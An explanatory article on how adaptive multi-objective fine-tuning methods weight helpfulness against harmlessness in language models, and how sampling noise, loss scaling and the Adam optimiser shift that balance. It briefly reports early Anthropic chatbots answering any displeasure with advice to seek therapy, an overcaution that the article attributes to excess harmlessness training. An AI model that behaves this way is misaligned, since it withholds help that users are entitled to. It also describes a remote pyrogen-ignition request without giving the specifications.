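# How sampling noise affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in adaptive multi-objective fine-tuning

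## What does it mean for training to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness?

Developers fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training them further after they have learned to predict text. Two of the main goals are helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks, and harmlessness, which means withholding material that could hurt somebody. Most requests raise no conflict between the two, and a model's balance is how it leans when they do conflict. At every step of training, adaptive multi-objective methods use a small random sample of the data to recompute how much each goal counts. This raises the questions of whether a second training run would reach the same balance and whether that balance reflects anything the developers intended.

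*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user asks what current, battery type, wire length and circuit resistance are needed to ignite two grams of pyrogen from 25 metres away. Pyrogen is common in fireworks, so the user may be preparing a display, but the same figures would also help someone planning to use an explosive device. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, but refused a more sinister-sounding request for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a different safety method, withheld the specifications and pointed to fireworks standards and licensed operators.

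Training ends at one set of model parameters out of many, and those parameters determine how the model handles the pyrogen request. Training therefore chooses among such replies only in a loose sense, and we still need to explain why it ends at those parameters rather than others.

### From preferences to losses

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers learn one from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the more helpful one or, for a separate dataset, the more harmless one.

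Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Developers train a model to follow instructions. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). Then they let the language model generate responses and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Fitting the reward model means minimising a loss, a number that is small when the network's output agrees with the data. For a pair in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

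−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69; a lead of 2 for the preferred response gives 0.88 and 0.13.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Its loss is −log σ( β[h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)] ), where h(y) is the logarithm of π(y|x)/πref(y|x). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, πref is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, and Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, keep a separate set of preference pairs for each goal, which gives one DPO loss per goal. Below,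 f1 is the helpfulness loss and f2 is the harmlessness loss.

Adding the same constant to every reward score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. A one-point lead means only that the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring response, whether the comparison concerns a clumsy sentence or a weapon. A developer therefore can't determine how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harmlessness from separate datasets for each, and needs another basis for that tradeoff.

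The conflict extends beyond a few odd requests. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. In their opening example, an email request that raises a privacy concern, the harmlessness model scores a refusal higher and the helpfulness model scores an informative answer higher. The mixed model also favours the answer, but less strongly. Over whole sets of test tasks, the mixed models kept only 57% of the correct verdicts that at least one specialised model had reached on helpfulness tasks, and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Researchers at Anthropic had reported the same tension in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where preference models trained on one goal alone did far worse than chance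 on the other. Some of their early chatbots answered any expression of displeasure with advice to seek therapy. The researchers attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### The Pareto front

With two goals, one model is clearly better than another, or dominates it, only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that such models reach, where neither goal can improve unless the other gets worse. For example, in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B in several ways on a dataset of safety-related prompts and scored the outcomes (higher is better).

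| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, exponent 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, exponent 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, is the basic adaptive method, and GAPO is a variant that rescales the gradients by their length. Both versions of GAPO, with exponents 1 and 2, dominate MGDA here, but neither dominates the other. Moving from exponent 1 to exponent 2 raises helpfulness by 0.19 points and lowers harmlessness by 1.11. If that difference is larger than the scatter between repeated runs, the choice of exponent, a technical setting, has shifted the balance, and calling both outcomes efficient would not help a developer choose between them.

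Training cannot see the front directly. What it has is the gradient of each loss, the list of numbers that tells how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Write g1 and g2 for the gradients of f1 and f2. They conflict, in the definition that *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses, when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so that following one gradient alone raises the other loss. Conflict still leaves room for progress. Two gradients at 120 degrees conflict, yet some steps lower both losses. Room runs out at a Pareto-stationary point, where a weight λ between 0 and 1 exists such that

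λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2 = 0.

At a Pareto stationary point, the two gradients point in opposite directions or one of them is zero, and no small step improves both goals. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) notes that the converse holds if the losses are strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). A neural network's losses are not, so training can stop at a stationary point that another model dominates.

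### Why efficiency does not pick a point

A sketch with a single parameter θ shows the difficulty (own calculation, for illustration only). Let θ measure how readily a model answers risky requests, and suppose that

f1 = ½(1 − θ)² and f2 = ½θ².

The helpfulness loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the harmlessness loss at θ = 0. Their gradients, g1 = θ − 1 and g2 = θ, have opposite signs everywhere in between. The weighted gradient λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2 equals θ − λ, which is zero at θ = λ. Every θ from 0 to 1 is therefore Pareto stationary, each for a different weight, and also Pareto optimal because the losses are strongly convex. At θ = 0.7, the helpfulness loss is 0.045 and the harmlessness loss is 0.245; at θ = 0.3, these values are swapped. The losses alone don't determine which point is better, so a developer has to decide which objective matters more.

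Fixed weighting supplies such a view from outside. The developer picks λ before training and minimises λ·f1 + (1 − λ)·f2, which in the sketch ends at θ = λ. The correspondence is seldom so neat. Multiply f1 by 4, as a change of units might, and equal weights lead to θ = 0.8 instead of 0.5, although the set of efficient models has not changed at all. The Anthropic researchers found that the size of the network matters too. When they raised the multiplier on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Weighted sums also have a blind spot, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, describe in their survey: they reach only the convex parts of a front, and on a concave front they find only its endpoints. (A weighted sum is not the only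 way to fix a trade-off in advance. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that a severe violation earned nothing however helpful it was.)

Adaptive weighting recomputes λ during training from the current gradients, losses or rewards. MGDA, for instance, uses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Its attraction is that each step, if small enough and computed from exact gradients, improves both goals for as long as that is possible. In the sketch, though, MGDA started at θ = 1.5 converges to 1, started at −0.5 it converges to 0, and started at 0.4 it never moves, because 0.4 is already efficient. The starting point alone settles the balance. Real models have billions of parameters and a less trivial path to the front, but the same gap remains: a rule that stops when no joint improvement is left has no preference among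 the places where it might stop. Chen and colleagues make this complaint about MGDA in language-model training, that it "may converge to arbitrary Pareto-critical points" with no regard to the trade-off a user asked for. (Pareto-critical is another word for Pareto-stationary.)

### Where sampling noise enters

The discussion so far has assumed exact gradients. In practice, a developer computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random portion of the data, because a full pass at every step would take too much computation. Sampling noise is the difference between a quantity computed on a random sample and its value on all the data. Much of the randomness in a run comes from a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator; the same seed gives the same sequence of random draws. Noise enters a training run at several stages, and the seed controls only some of them.

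Choosing a balance begins with the preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the reward as something developers estimate from a finite set of noisy comparisons, so another round of collection would give another estimate. The choice of annotators also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper also reports that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it is not purely sampling noise, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not average it away.

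The order of the batches determines which gradient the model receives at each step. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a seed affects fine-tuning mainly through batch order and the initial values of newly added parameters. In an adaptive method, batch order affects both the gradients and the weights that combine them, because each batch supplies both.

Reinforcement learning also trains on responses sampled from the model itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, point out that in group relative policy optimisation, one such method, the training signal depends on how rewards differ among answers sampled from the current model. A different draw of answers gives a different signal. Variation between reinforcement-learning runs can be large. In *Why2Speak* (2026), results differed more between runs that changed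 only the seed than between the two reward objectives being compared.

Finally, the reward model is itself the product of a random training run. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were trained on the same data but gave the same responses substantially different scores. Part of that spread may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses, but disagreement about which response is best is harder to dismiss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that two reward models built on networks with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses, out of a set of 16, more than half the time, and that a language model trained with either reward model took on that reward model's preferences.

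Standard DPO on a fixed dataset avoids the last two sources of noise because it neither samples responses during training nor uses a reward model. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only part of the noise, since the new runs redraw the batches but normally keep the same preference pairs and, in RLHF, the same reward model. Results can also vary between runs with the same seed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained five times with the seed fixed at 42 to measure how much rounding and hardware contribute.

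### Two ways for a balance to be arbitrary

Training again with a different seed may change the balance, so that the model answers more or fewer risky requests. This can happen even in ordinary fine-tuning. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), runs that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82. Lambert advises developers to run several seeds on their best settings for the final model to find the strongest result. When they do, the candidates differ by chance, but a person still chooses among them and may or may not consider the balance.

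Training can also reach the same balance in every run without anyone having chosen it, because the balance can depend on a quantity that nobody selected to express their values. In the sketch, changing the loss scale by a factor of 4 moved the outcome from 0.5 to 0.8. Gradient length can also affect the balance. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that standard MGDA tends to give too much weight to whichever goal has the smaller gradient, and they argue more generally that common weighting choices favour goals that are easier to optimise or better represented in the data. Noise can have an effect too, because random errors make a gradient longer on average, so a weighting rule that responds to length will also respond to noise. A noisier harmlessness dataset could therefore shift the weights in the same direction in every run.

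Whether the balance repeats across runs and whether somebody chose it are separate questions, and their answers may differ. In the sketch, fixed weighting at λ = 0.7 with noisy gradients gives a slightly different balance each time, but the results centre on θ = 0.7, a number that somebody picked. MGDA with exact gradients and a fixed start gives the same balance on every run, although nobody picked it. Fixing the seed removes most of the visible scatter but does not change the reason for the outcome. Larger batches reduce the noise and any shift it causes, but they do not change the effect of loss scale.

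## How do adaptive methods compute the weights?

Adaptive methods compute their weights from loss scale and gradient length, so either can shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The basic rule comes from MGDA, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012. Several later methods for language models change either the rule's input gradients or its output weights. The calculations below use exact gradients, so any shift they show toward one objective would remain even without sampling noise.

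### The shortest combined gradient

At each step, MGDA uses the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2‖²,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Picture the two gradients as arrows from a common origin. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the tip of the combined gradient moves in a straight line from the tip of g2 to the tip of g1, and MGDA picks the point on that line nearest the origin. To find it, write the combined gradient as g2 + λ(g1 − g2) and expand the squared length:

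‖g2‖² − 2λ(g2 − g1)·g2 + λ²‖g1 − g2‖².

The dot between two vectors is their inner product, which is negative when they conflict. The expression is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = (g2 − g1)·g2 / ‖g1 − g2‖².

If λ comes out below 0, MGDA sets it to 0, and if above 1, to 1. This clipping happens only when the shorter gradient's length divided by the longer's is less than the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients are nearly parallel, a slight difference in length is enough to cause clipping. When they conflict, λ always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

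Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 1, the harmlessness gradient has length 2, and the angle between them is 120 degrees (own calculation). Their inner product is −1, so the weight on helpfulness is λ = (4 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. A small step of size η against a direction d lowers a loss with gradient g by about η(g·d). With these weights, both losses fall by about 3η/7. Equal weights would lower the harmlessness loss by about 1.5η and leave the helpfulness loss roughly unchanged.

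The two losses fall equally because the combined gradient d, the shortest vector from the origin to the line between the tips of g1 and g2, is perpendicular to that line. This means d·(g1 − g2) = 0, so d·g1 = d·g2. Li and colleagues prove the same for any number of objectives whose weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. If MGDA clips λ and follows only the shorter gradient, the other loss falls by at least as much.

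MGDA's problem is also equivalent to a second one, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out: find the direction in which the smallest improvement is as large as possible. To see why, let u be any direction of length 1 and suppose that training moves against it. The losses fall at rates g1·u and g2·u. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds a weighted average of them, so for every λ

min(g1·u, g2·u) ≤ (λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2)·u ≤ ‖λ·g1 + (1 − λ)·g2‖.

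MGDA's λ minimizes the right-hand side. The length of MGDA's combined gradient is therefore the maximum rate at which any direction can lower both losses, and the direction of that gradient achieves it. In the example, this rate is √(3/7), about 0.65. If the length is zero, no direction improves both goals and the model is Pareto stationary.

### Why the smaller gradient gets more weight

When the gradients are perpendicular, their inner product is zero and the formula reduces to

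λ/(1 − λ) = (‖g2‖/‖g1‖)².

A gradient half as long as another gets four times the weight. This follows from the second form of the problem. A loss with a short gradient falls slowly per unit of distance, so it usually improves least, and the only way to raise the smallest improvement is to turn the step towards reducing that loss.

MGDA equalises the improvements in the losses as the developer has scaled them, so its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on that scaling. Multiplying the helpfulness loss f1 by 4 moved fixed weighting towards helpfulness in the one-parameter sketch, but it moves MGDA away from helpfulness. MGDA still lowers both losses by equal amounts, but one unit of the new helpfulness loss is only a quarter of an old unit. Measured in the old units, helpfulness therefore improves a quarter as fast as harmlessness (own calculation, for weights strictly between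 0 and 1).

A gradient can also be short because a goal has little left to gain. Li and colleagues object that MGDA may then put most of the weight on that goal and too little on the one that still needs work. Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a two-parameter problem in which this stops training altogether. One loss is a plain bowl with its minimum at the point (0, 1). The other is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and rises steeply away from it. The point (0, 1) lies on the circle, so it minimises both losses and there is no trade-off. Starting from (0.8, −0.2), MGDA reaches the circle and stalls there. The second loss has zero gradient on the circle, so putting all the weight on it gives a combined gradient of length zero. Every point on the circle is therefore Pareto stationary, although (0, 1) dominates all the others.

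### Rescaling the gradients first

GAPO, the variant that Li and colleagues proposed, changes the gradients before it computes the weights. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute one gradient per goal, using that goal's reward model.
2. Divide each gradient by its own length raised to a power p.
3. Solve MGDA's problem for the rescaled gradients.
4. Update the model with the weighted sum of the rescaled gradients.

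Setting p = 0 gives MGDA. With p = 1, every gradient has length 1. With p = 2, a gradient of length 2 becomes one of length ½, so long gradients become short. Li and colleagues prove that when the weights lie strictly between 0 and 1, each goal's improvement is proportional to the p-th power of its gradient's original length. A larger p therefore gives a larger share of the improvement to the goal with the longer gradient, which they take to be the less developed one.

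With two goals and p = 1, solving MGDA's problem is unnecessary (own calculation). If c is the inner product of the two unit gradients, MGDA's formula gives λ = (1 − c)/(2 − 2c), which is ½ at any angle unless the gradients coincide, in which case any λ gives the same step. The update is therefore always the plain average of the two unit gradients, and all the adaptation comes from dividing each gradient by its length. That division also removes the dependence on loss scale, because multiplying a loss by 4 doesn't change the direction of its gradient.

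The rules can be compared by writing each one's step as a weighted sum of the original gradients g1 and g2. The step's direction depends only on the ratio of the coefficient on g1 to the coefficient on g2. For perpendicular gradients, this ratio is (‖g2‖/‖g1‖) raised to the power 2 − p, which gives (‖g2‖/‖g1‖)² for MGDA, ‖g2‖/‖g1‖ for p = 1, and 1 for p = 2. The table gives the ratio at three angles between the gradients when ‖g1‖ = 1 and ‖g2‖ = 2 (own calculation).

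| Rule | 60° | 90° | 120° | Fall in f1 : fall in f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | depends on the angle |
| MGDA | g1 only | 4 | 2.5 | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 : 2 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | g2 only | 1 | 1.6 | 1 : 4 |

At 90 degrees, GAPO with p = 2 takes the same direction as equal fixed weights. In the 60-degree column, MGDA follows only the helpfulness gradient and GAPO with p = 2 follows only the harmlessness gradient, even though the two gradients do not conflict. A developer who switches between these methods for reasons unrelated to safety therefore still changes which goal determines the step.

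The main text of the GAPO paper multiplies the weights by the rescaled gradients, but the update rule in its appendix multiplies them by the raw losses. Under the appendix rule, setting p = 1 with two goals gives each goal a fixed weight of one half. With p = 2 and the 120-degree gradients above, the weights would be 2/7 on helpfulness and 5/7 on harmlessness, and the helpfulness loss would rise (own calculation). Anyone repeating the experiments would need to know which rule the code follows.

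To save memory, Li and colleagues use the gradients of the last layer instead of the full gradients, since two full gradients of a seven-billion-parameter model contain about fourteen billion numbers. The inner product of two full gradients is the sum of the inner products in each layer, so two goals can agree in the last layer and conflict in the rest of the network. In that case, weights computed from the last layer do not guarantee that both goals improve.

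MGDA-Decoupled, from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, divides each gradient by its loss instead of its length. It solves MGDA's problem for g1/f1 and g2/f2, then applies the resulting weights to the original gradients. The goal with the smaller ratio of gradient length to loss gets the larger weight, because a small ratio suggests that the goal is far from its optimum. For example, a loss of 0.6 with a gradient of length 0.1 would reach zero after a distance of about 6 if the slope stayed constant. In the problem with the circle, the second loss shrinks faster than its gradient as the model approaches the circle, so its ratio grows, its weight falls, and the model goes on to (0, 1). MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA on unit gradients and 1,201 for equal fixed weights.

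The estimate of distance is less dependable for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO training begins with a model identical to its frozen copy, so both losses start at 0.69, and dividing both gradients by the same number leaves MGDA's weights unchanged. MGDA-Decoupled therefore starts with the same weights as MGDA and differs from it only once the losses separate. The estimate also assumes that each loss can get close to zero. If annotators reverse their harmlessness judgement at random on 20% of comparisons, no model can bring that loss below about 0.50 without memorising individual pairs. As training approaches this floor, the harmlessness gradient shrinks while the loss stays near 0.50, so the rule gives harmlessness more and more weight even though its loss can barely fall any further (own calculation).

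A step of MGDA-Decoupled does not have to improve both goals either, because the method computes the weights from one pair of gradients and applies them to another. For example, take two gradients of length 1 at 120 degrees, with losses of 1 and 2. The weights are 2/7 and 5/7. Applied to the original gradients, they lower the second loss at a rate of 4/7 and raise the first at a rate of 1/14 (own calculation). A developer may accept this because the goal with the larger loss improves, but the method gives up the improvement in both goals that made MGDA attractive.

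### Starting from weights that a user chose

None of the rules above lets the user specify that harmlessness matters, say, four times as much as helpfulness. Li and colleagues allow this in a variant called P-GAPO, which scales both gradients to length 1 and sums them with user-supplied weights instead of solving an MGDA problem. A weight of 0.8 is then a share of the update direction, regardless of the scale of the losses.

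RACO, from Chen and colleagues, starts from the user's weights and corrects the step when the gradients conflict. The user's weight on helpfulness is w.

1. Compute the user-weighted gradient g0 = w·g1 + (1 − w)·g2.
2. Find correction weights q and 1 − q. With G = q·g1 + (1 − q)·g2, they minimise G·g0 + c‖g0‖‖G‖, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.
3. Clip each correction weight so that it does not exceed the user's weight for the same goal, and recompute G.
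4. Rescale G to length c‖g0‖, add it to g0, and step against the sum.

Without the clipping, this is conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an earlier method for training one network on several tasks. CAGrad searches all directions within a distance c‖g0‖ of g0 for the one that maximizes the smallest improvement on any task. At c = 0, the only direction left is g0, so the method is fixed weighting. With two goals, the algorithm carries out step 2 by solving a quadratic equation and comparing the roots between 0 and 1 with the endpoints.

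Chen and colleagues added the clipping because they found that the correction could overshoot towards the goal the user cares about less. They attribute this to the unequal weights and the noise in high-dimensional gradients, but the overshoot also occurs with exact gradients. The table uses the earlier pair of gradients, with lengths 1 and 2 at 120 degrees, a user's weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and c = 0.4. It shows how fast each loss falls per unit of distance moved (own calculation).

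| Update | Coefficient on g1 ÷ coefficient on g2 | Fall in f1 | Fall in f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| CAGrad correction, no clipping | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| RACO | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Without clipping, the correction turns the step all the way to MGDA's direction, regardless of the user's 80:20 preference. The correction weights are 0.36 on helpfulness and 0.64 on harmlessness. Clipping lowers the harmlessness weight to 0.20 and leaves the helpfulness weight unchanged. Because step 4 rescales G, only the ratio of the weights matters. That ratio is now about 64:36, which is closer to the user's 80:20 but still some way from it.

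The user's weights influence where training ends more than they influence any single step, since Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem ties the end point to the user-weighted loss. The individual steps also depend heavily on c. After trying several values per model family, Chen and colleagues chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma, and 0.8 for the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. For the same user weights, the correction is therefore twice as strong in those base models as in instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama.

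### Weights from rewards instead of gradients

In reinforcement learning, developers can also compute the weights from the scores that reward models give to sampled responses. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, do this in a method called PAMA, mainly to save computation. They estimate that MGDA's inner products take about 10¹² operations per step for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, which they call infeasible. That is small compared with the rest of the step. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, by a common rule of thumb, so a batch of 10,000 tokens already needs 6 × 10¹⁴ (own calculation). Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the overhead negligible with four objectives, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The memory needed to store the separate gradients is a more serious constraint.

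PAMA (He and Maghsudi) replaces each gradient with a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. For one sampled response, each goal's gradient is its advantage multiplied by a vector that is the same for all goals, so minimising the length of the combined gradient means bringing a weighted average of the advantages as close to zero as possible. If all the advantages are positive, the average closest to zero is the smallest advantage, and that goal gets all the weight. If their signs differ, the average can be exactly zero. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero before this calculation, to make training more stable. The remaining signal is the smallest of the resulting advantages, so a response with advantages of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness counts as 0.5, and one with 2 and −1 counts as 0.

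On this reading, PAMA reinforces only responses that are better than expected on both goals, so a safe but unhelpful refusal or a helpful but dangerous answer has no effect on the model. The shortcut also discards the angle between the gradients. The two gradients can point in different directions because the shared vector differs from response to response across a batch, but He and Maghsudi leave the averaging over responses out of their derivation. PAMA's weights may therefore differ from MGDA's on the same batch.

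*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each goal in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the goal's rewards in the batch divided by their mean. For example, if helpfulness rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04, their coefficient is 0.05. If harmlessness rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their coefficient is 0.2. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. The idea is that once a model has mastered a goal, nearly all its responses get similar rewards, and the small differences between them are mostly noise. Developers can also multiply the weights by fixed priorities. He, Bi and colleagues tested the method on tool use and summarisation, not on helpfulness and harmlessness.

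Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not change the coefficient of variation, but adding a constant does, and scores from a reward model have no natural zero. SAW needs positive rewards, so it first subtracts the lowest possible score. For a learned reward model with no known minimum, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, so one bad response can change how much harmlessness counts in that step. Suppose harmlessness scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the helpfulness coefficient is 0.2. If the worst response in the batch scores −1, harmlessness gets a weight of 0.63. If it scores −3, and the mean and standard deviation barely change, the weight is 0.5 (own calculation).

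Other methods do not adjust the weights on the goals. For example, *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discards sampled responses on which the rewards disagree.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a limit on harm instead of choosing weights directly. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. To enforce the limit, training maximises reward minus ν times cost, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dividing this objective by 1 + ν gives a weight of 1/(1 + ν) on helpfulness and ν/(1 + ν) on harmlessness. Li and colleagues started ν at 1, which weights the two equally, and capped it at 10, where the weight on helpfulness is 0.09.

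Here the developer does make a value judgment by deciding how much harm is acceptable. That limit is meaningful only if the cost model has a meaningful zero, which comparisons between responses cannot provide, so someone also has to label responses as safe or unsafe. If the starting model already nearly meets the limit, the weight on harm can fall quickly, and training then does little more for harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect this happened with their model.

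### What Adam does to the combined gradient

MGDA guarantees that a small step directly against the combined gradient improves both goals. Instead of taking that step, developers usually pass the gradient to the Adam optimiser, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues do. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient's recent values and of their squares. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so parameters with large recent gradients take smaller steps relative to their gradients.

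With a single loss and no averaging over past steps, Adam's division still leaves a direction that lowers the loss, because it only shrinks some coordinates of the gradient relative to others. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two losses, the same division can produce a step that raises one of them. Suppose the helpfulness loss has gradient g1 = (3, −1) and the harmlessness loss has gradient g2 = (−1, 2). MGDA gives g1 a weight of λ = 0.4, and the combined gradient of (0.6, 0.8) lowers both losses at a rate of 1. If the first parameter's recent gradients have been four times as large as the second's, Adam divides the first entry by 4 relative to the second, and the step becomes (0.15, 0.8). The harmlessness loss then falls at a rate of 1.45, but the helpfulness loss rises at a rate of 0.35 (own calculation).

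Averaging over past steps can also make the optimiser's step oppose the current combined gradient when the accumulated history outweighs the current batch, as *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) points out. To prevent this, its method skips the update for every parameter where the step and the gradient disagree in sign.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) presents a method that follows the gradient of a primary goal and changes it only as much as needed to keep secondary goals improving. The paper guarantees this improvement only for the direction passed to the optimiser. Adam's step can point in a different direction, so the same limit applies to any method that adjusts gradients and then passes them to Adam.

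Adam can also cause problems when the weights change over time. Liu and colleagues prove that its running average of squared gradients mixes the current weights with earlier ones, so the scaling of each step partly reflects weights the method no longer uses. In their two-parameter demonstration, Adam stalled near the old optimum after the weights switched. The proof assumes that the weights vary independently of the gradients. This is reasonable when the weights come from slowly changing losses or from a user, but MGDA computes its weights from the gradients. The proof therefore doesn't cover MGDA, though the same problem may still occur there. Their fix rescales the combined gradient before Adam receives it, using separate statistics for the weights and the gradients.

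*Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation* (2020) runs Adam on each objective's gradient separately before computing the weights, rather than after. This makes the combined direction steadier and fits the weights to the step the model takes, but the guarantee that every objective improves applies to the processed gradients, not the current ones. Adam also changes the gradients' lengths, because it divides each gradient's running average by the square root of the running average of its squares. Much of a noisy gradient cancels in the first average while the second stays large, so the noisier objective ends up with the shorter vector, and MGDA gives it more weight.

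## How far do the weights move when the gradients are slightly wrong?

A minibatch only estimates the gradients, so MGDA solves a slightly wrong problem at every step. The effect depends on argmin stability, which is how little the solution of a minimisation problem moves when its data change slightly. MGDA's weights can be less stable than the step the model takes. A 1% error in the gradients can move λ from one half to 1, and the model may still take almost the same step.

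### One step as a quadratic program

*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) writes MGDA's problem for any number of objectives as a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The gradients are the columns of a matrix G, and MGDA minimises ‖Gλ‖², where λ is now a list of weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. The expanded square depends on the gradients only through their inner products, which form a small square matrix K. With two objectives, K contains ‖g1‖², ‖g2‖² and g1·g2, so these three numbers determine the weights, however many parameters the model has.

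Mathematicians studied the stability of such problems long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Bonnans and Shapiro (2000), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis*, let both the function and the set of permitted solutions depend on a parameter u. For MGDA, u stands for the gradients, and the permitted weights never change. This is the easier case. Daniel (1973), in *Stability of the solution of definite quadratic programs*, showed that with fixed constraints and a positive definite K, the solution moves by roughly the size of the perturbation. (If the constraints change too, the same conclusion needs much stronger assumptions.)

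K is positive definite when the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them is zero unless every coefficient is zero. Opposite gradients are not independent, and neither are the gradients at any Pareto-stationary point, which training moves towards. Daniel's result still applies once we eliminate one weight, which we can do because the two sum to 1. The squared length is then a parabola in λ, and its λ² coefficient, ‖g1 − g2‖², is positive unless the gradients are equal. The shallower the parabola, the further a slight tilt moves its lowest point. Attouch and Wets (1988), in *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, likewise describe a well-conditioned minimisation problem as one with some control over the curvature near the minimum.

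Two kinds of continuity help describe how the weights respond to gradient errors. A quantity is Lipschitz continuous if its error is at most a constant times the input error, as with the function 3x, where the constant is 3. Hölder continuity with exponent ½ is weaker and allows an error proportional to the square root of the input error. The function √x behaves this way near zero, where an input error of 0.0001 gives an output error of 0.01. Cutting the input error by a factor of 100 then cuts the output error by only a factor of 10. A quantity that jumps satisfies neither condition.

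In MGDA, the length of the combined gradient is a Lipschitz function of the objectives' gradients, the combined gradient itself is Hölder continuous with exponent ½, and the weights can jump.

### When the weights are unique

With two objectives, the weights are unique exactly when g1 ≠ g2. If the gradients are equal, every λ gives the same combined gradient. This happens, for example, at a point that minimises both losses, because both gradients are zero there.

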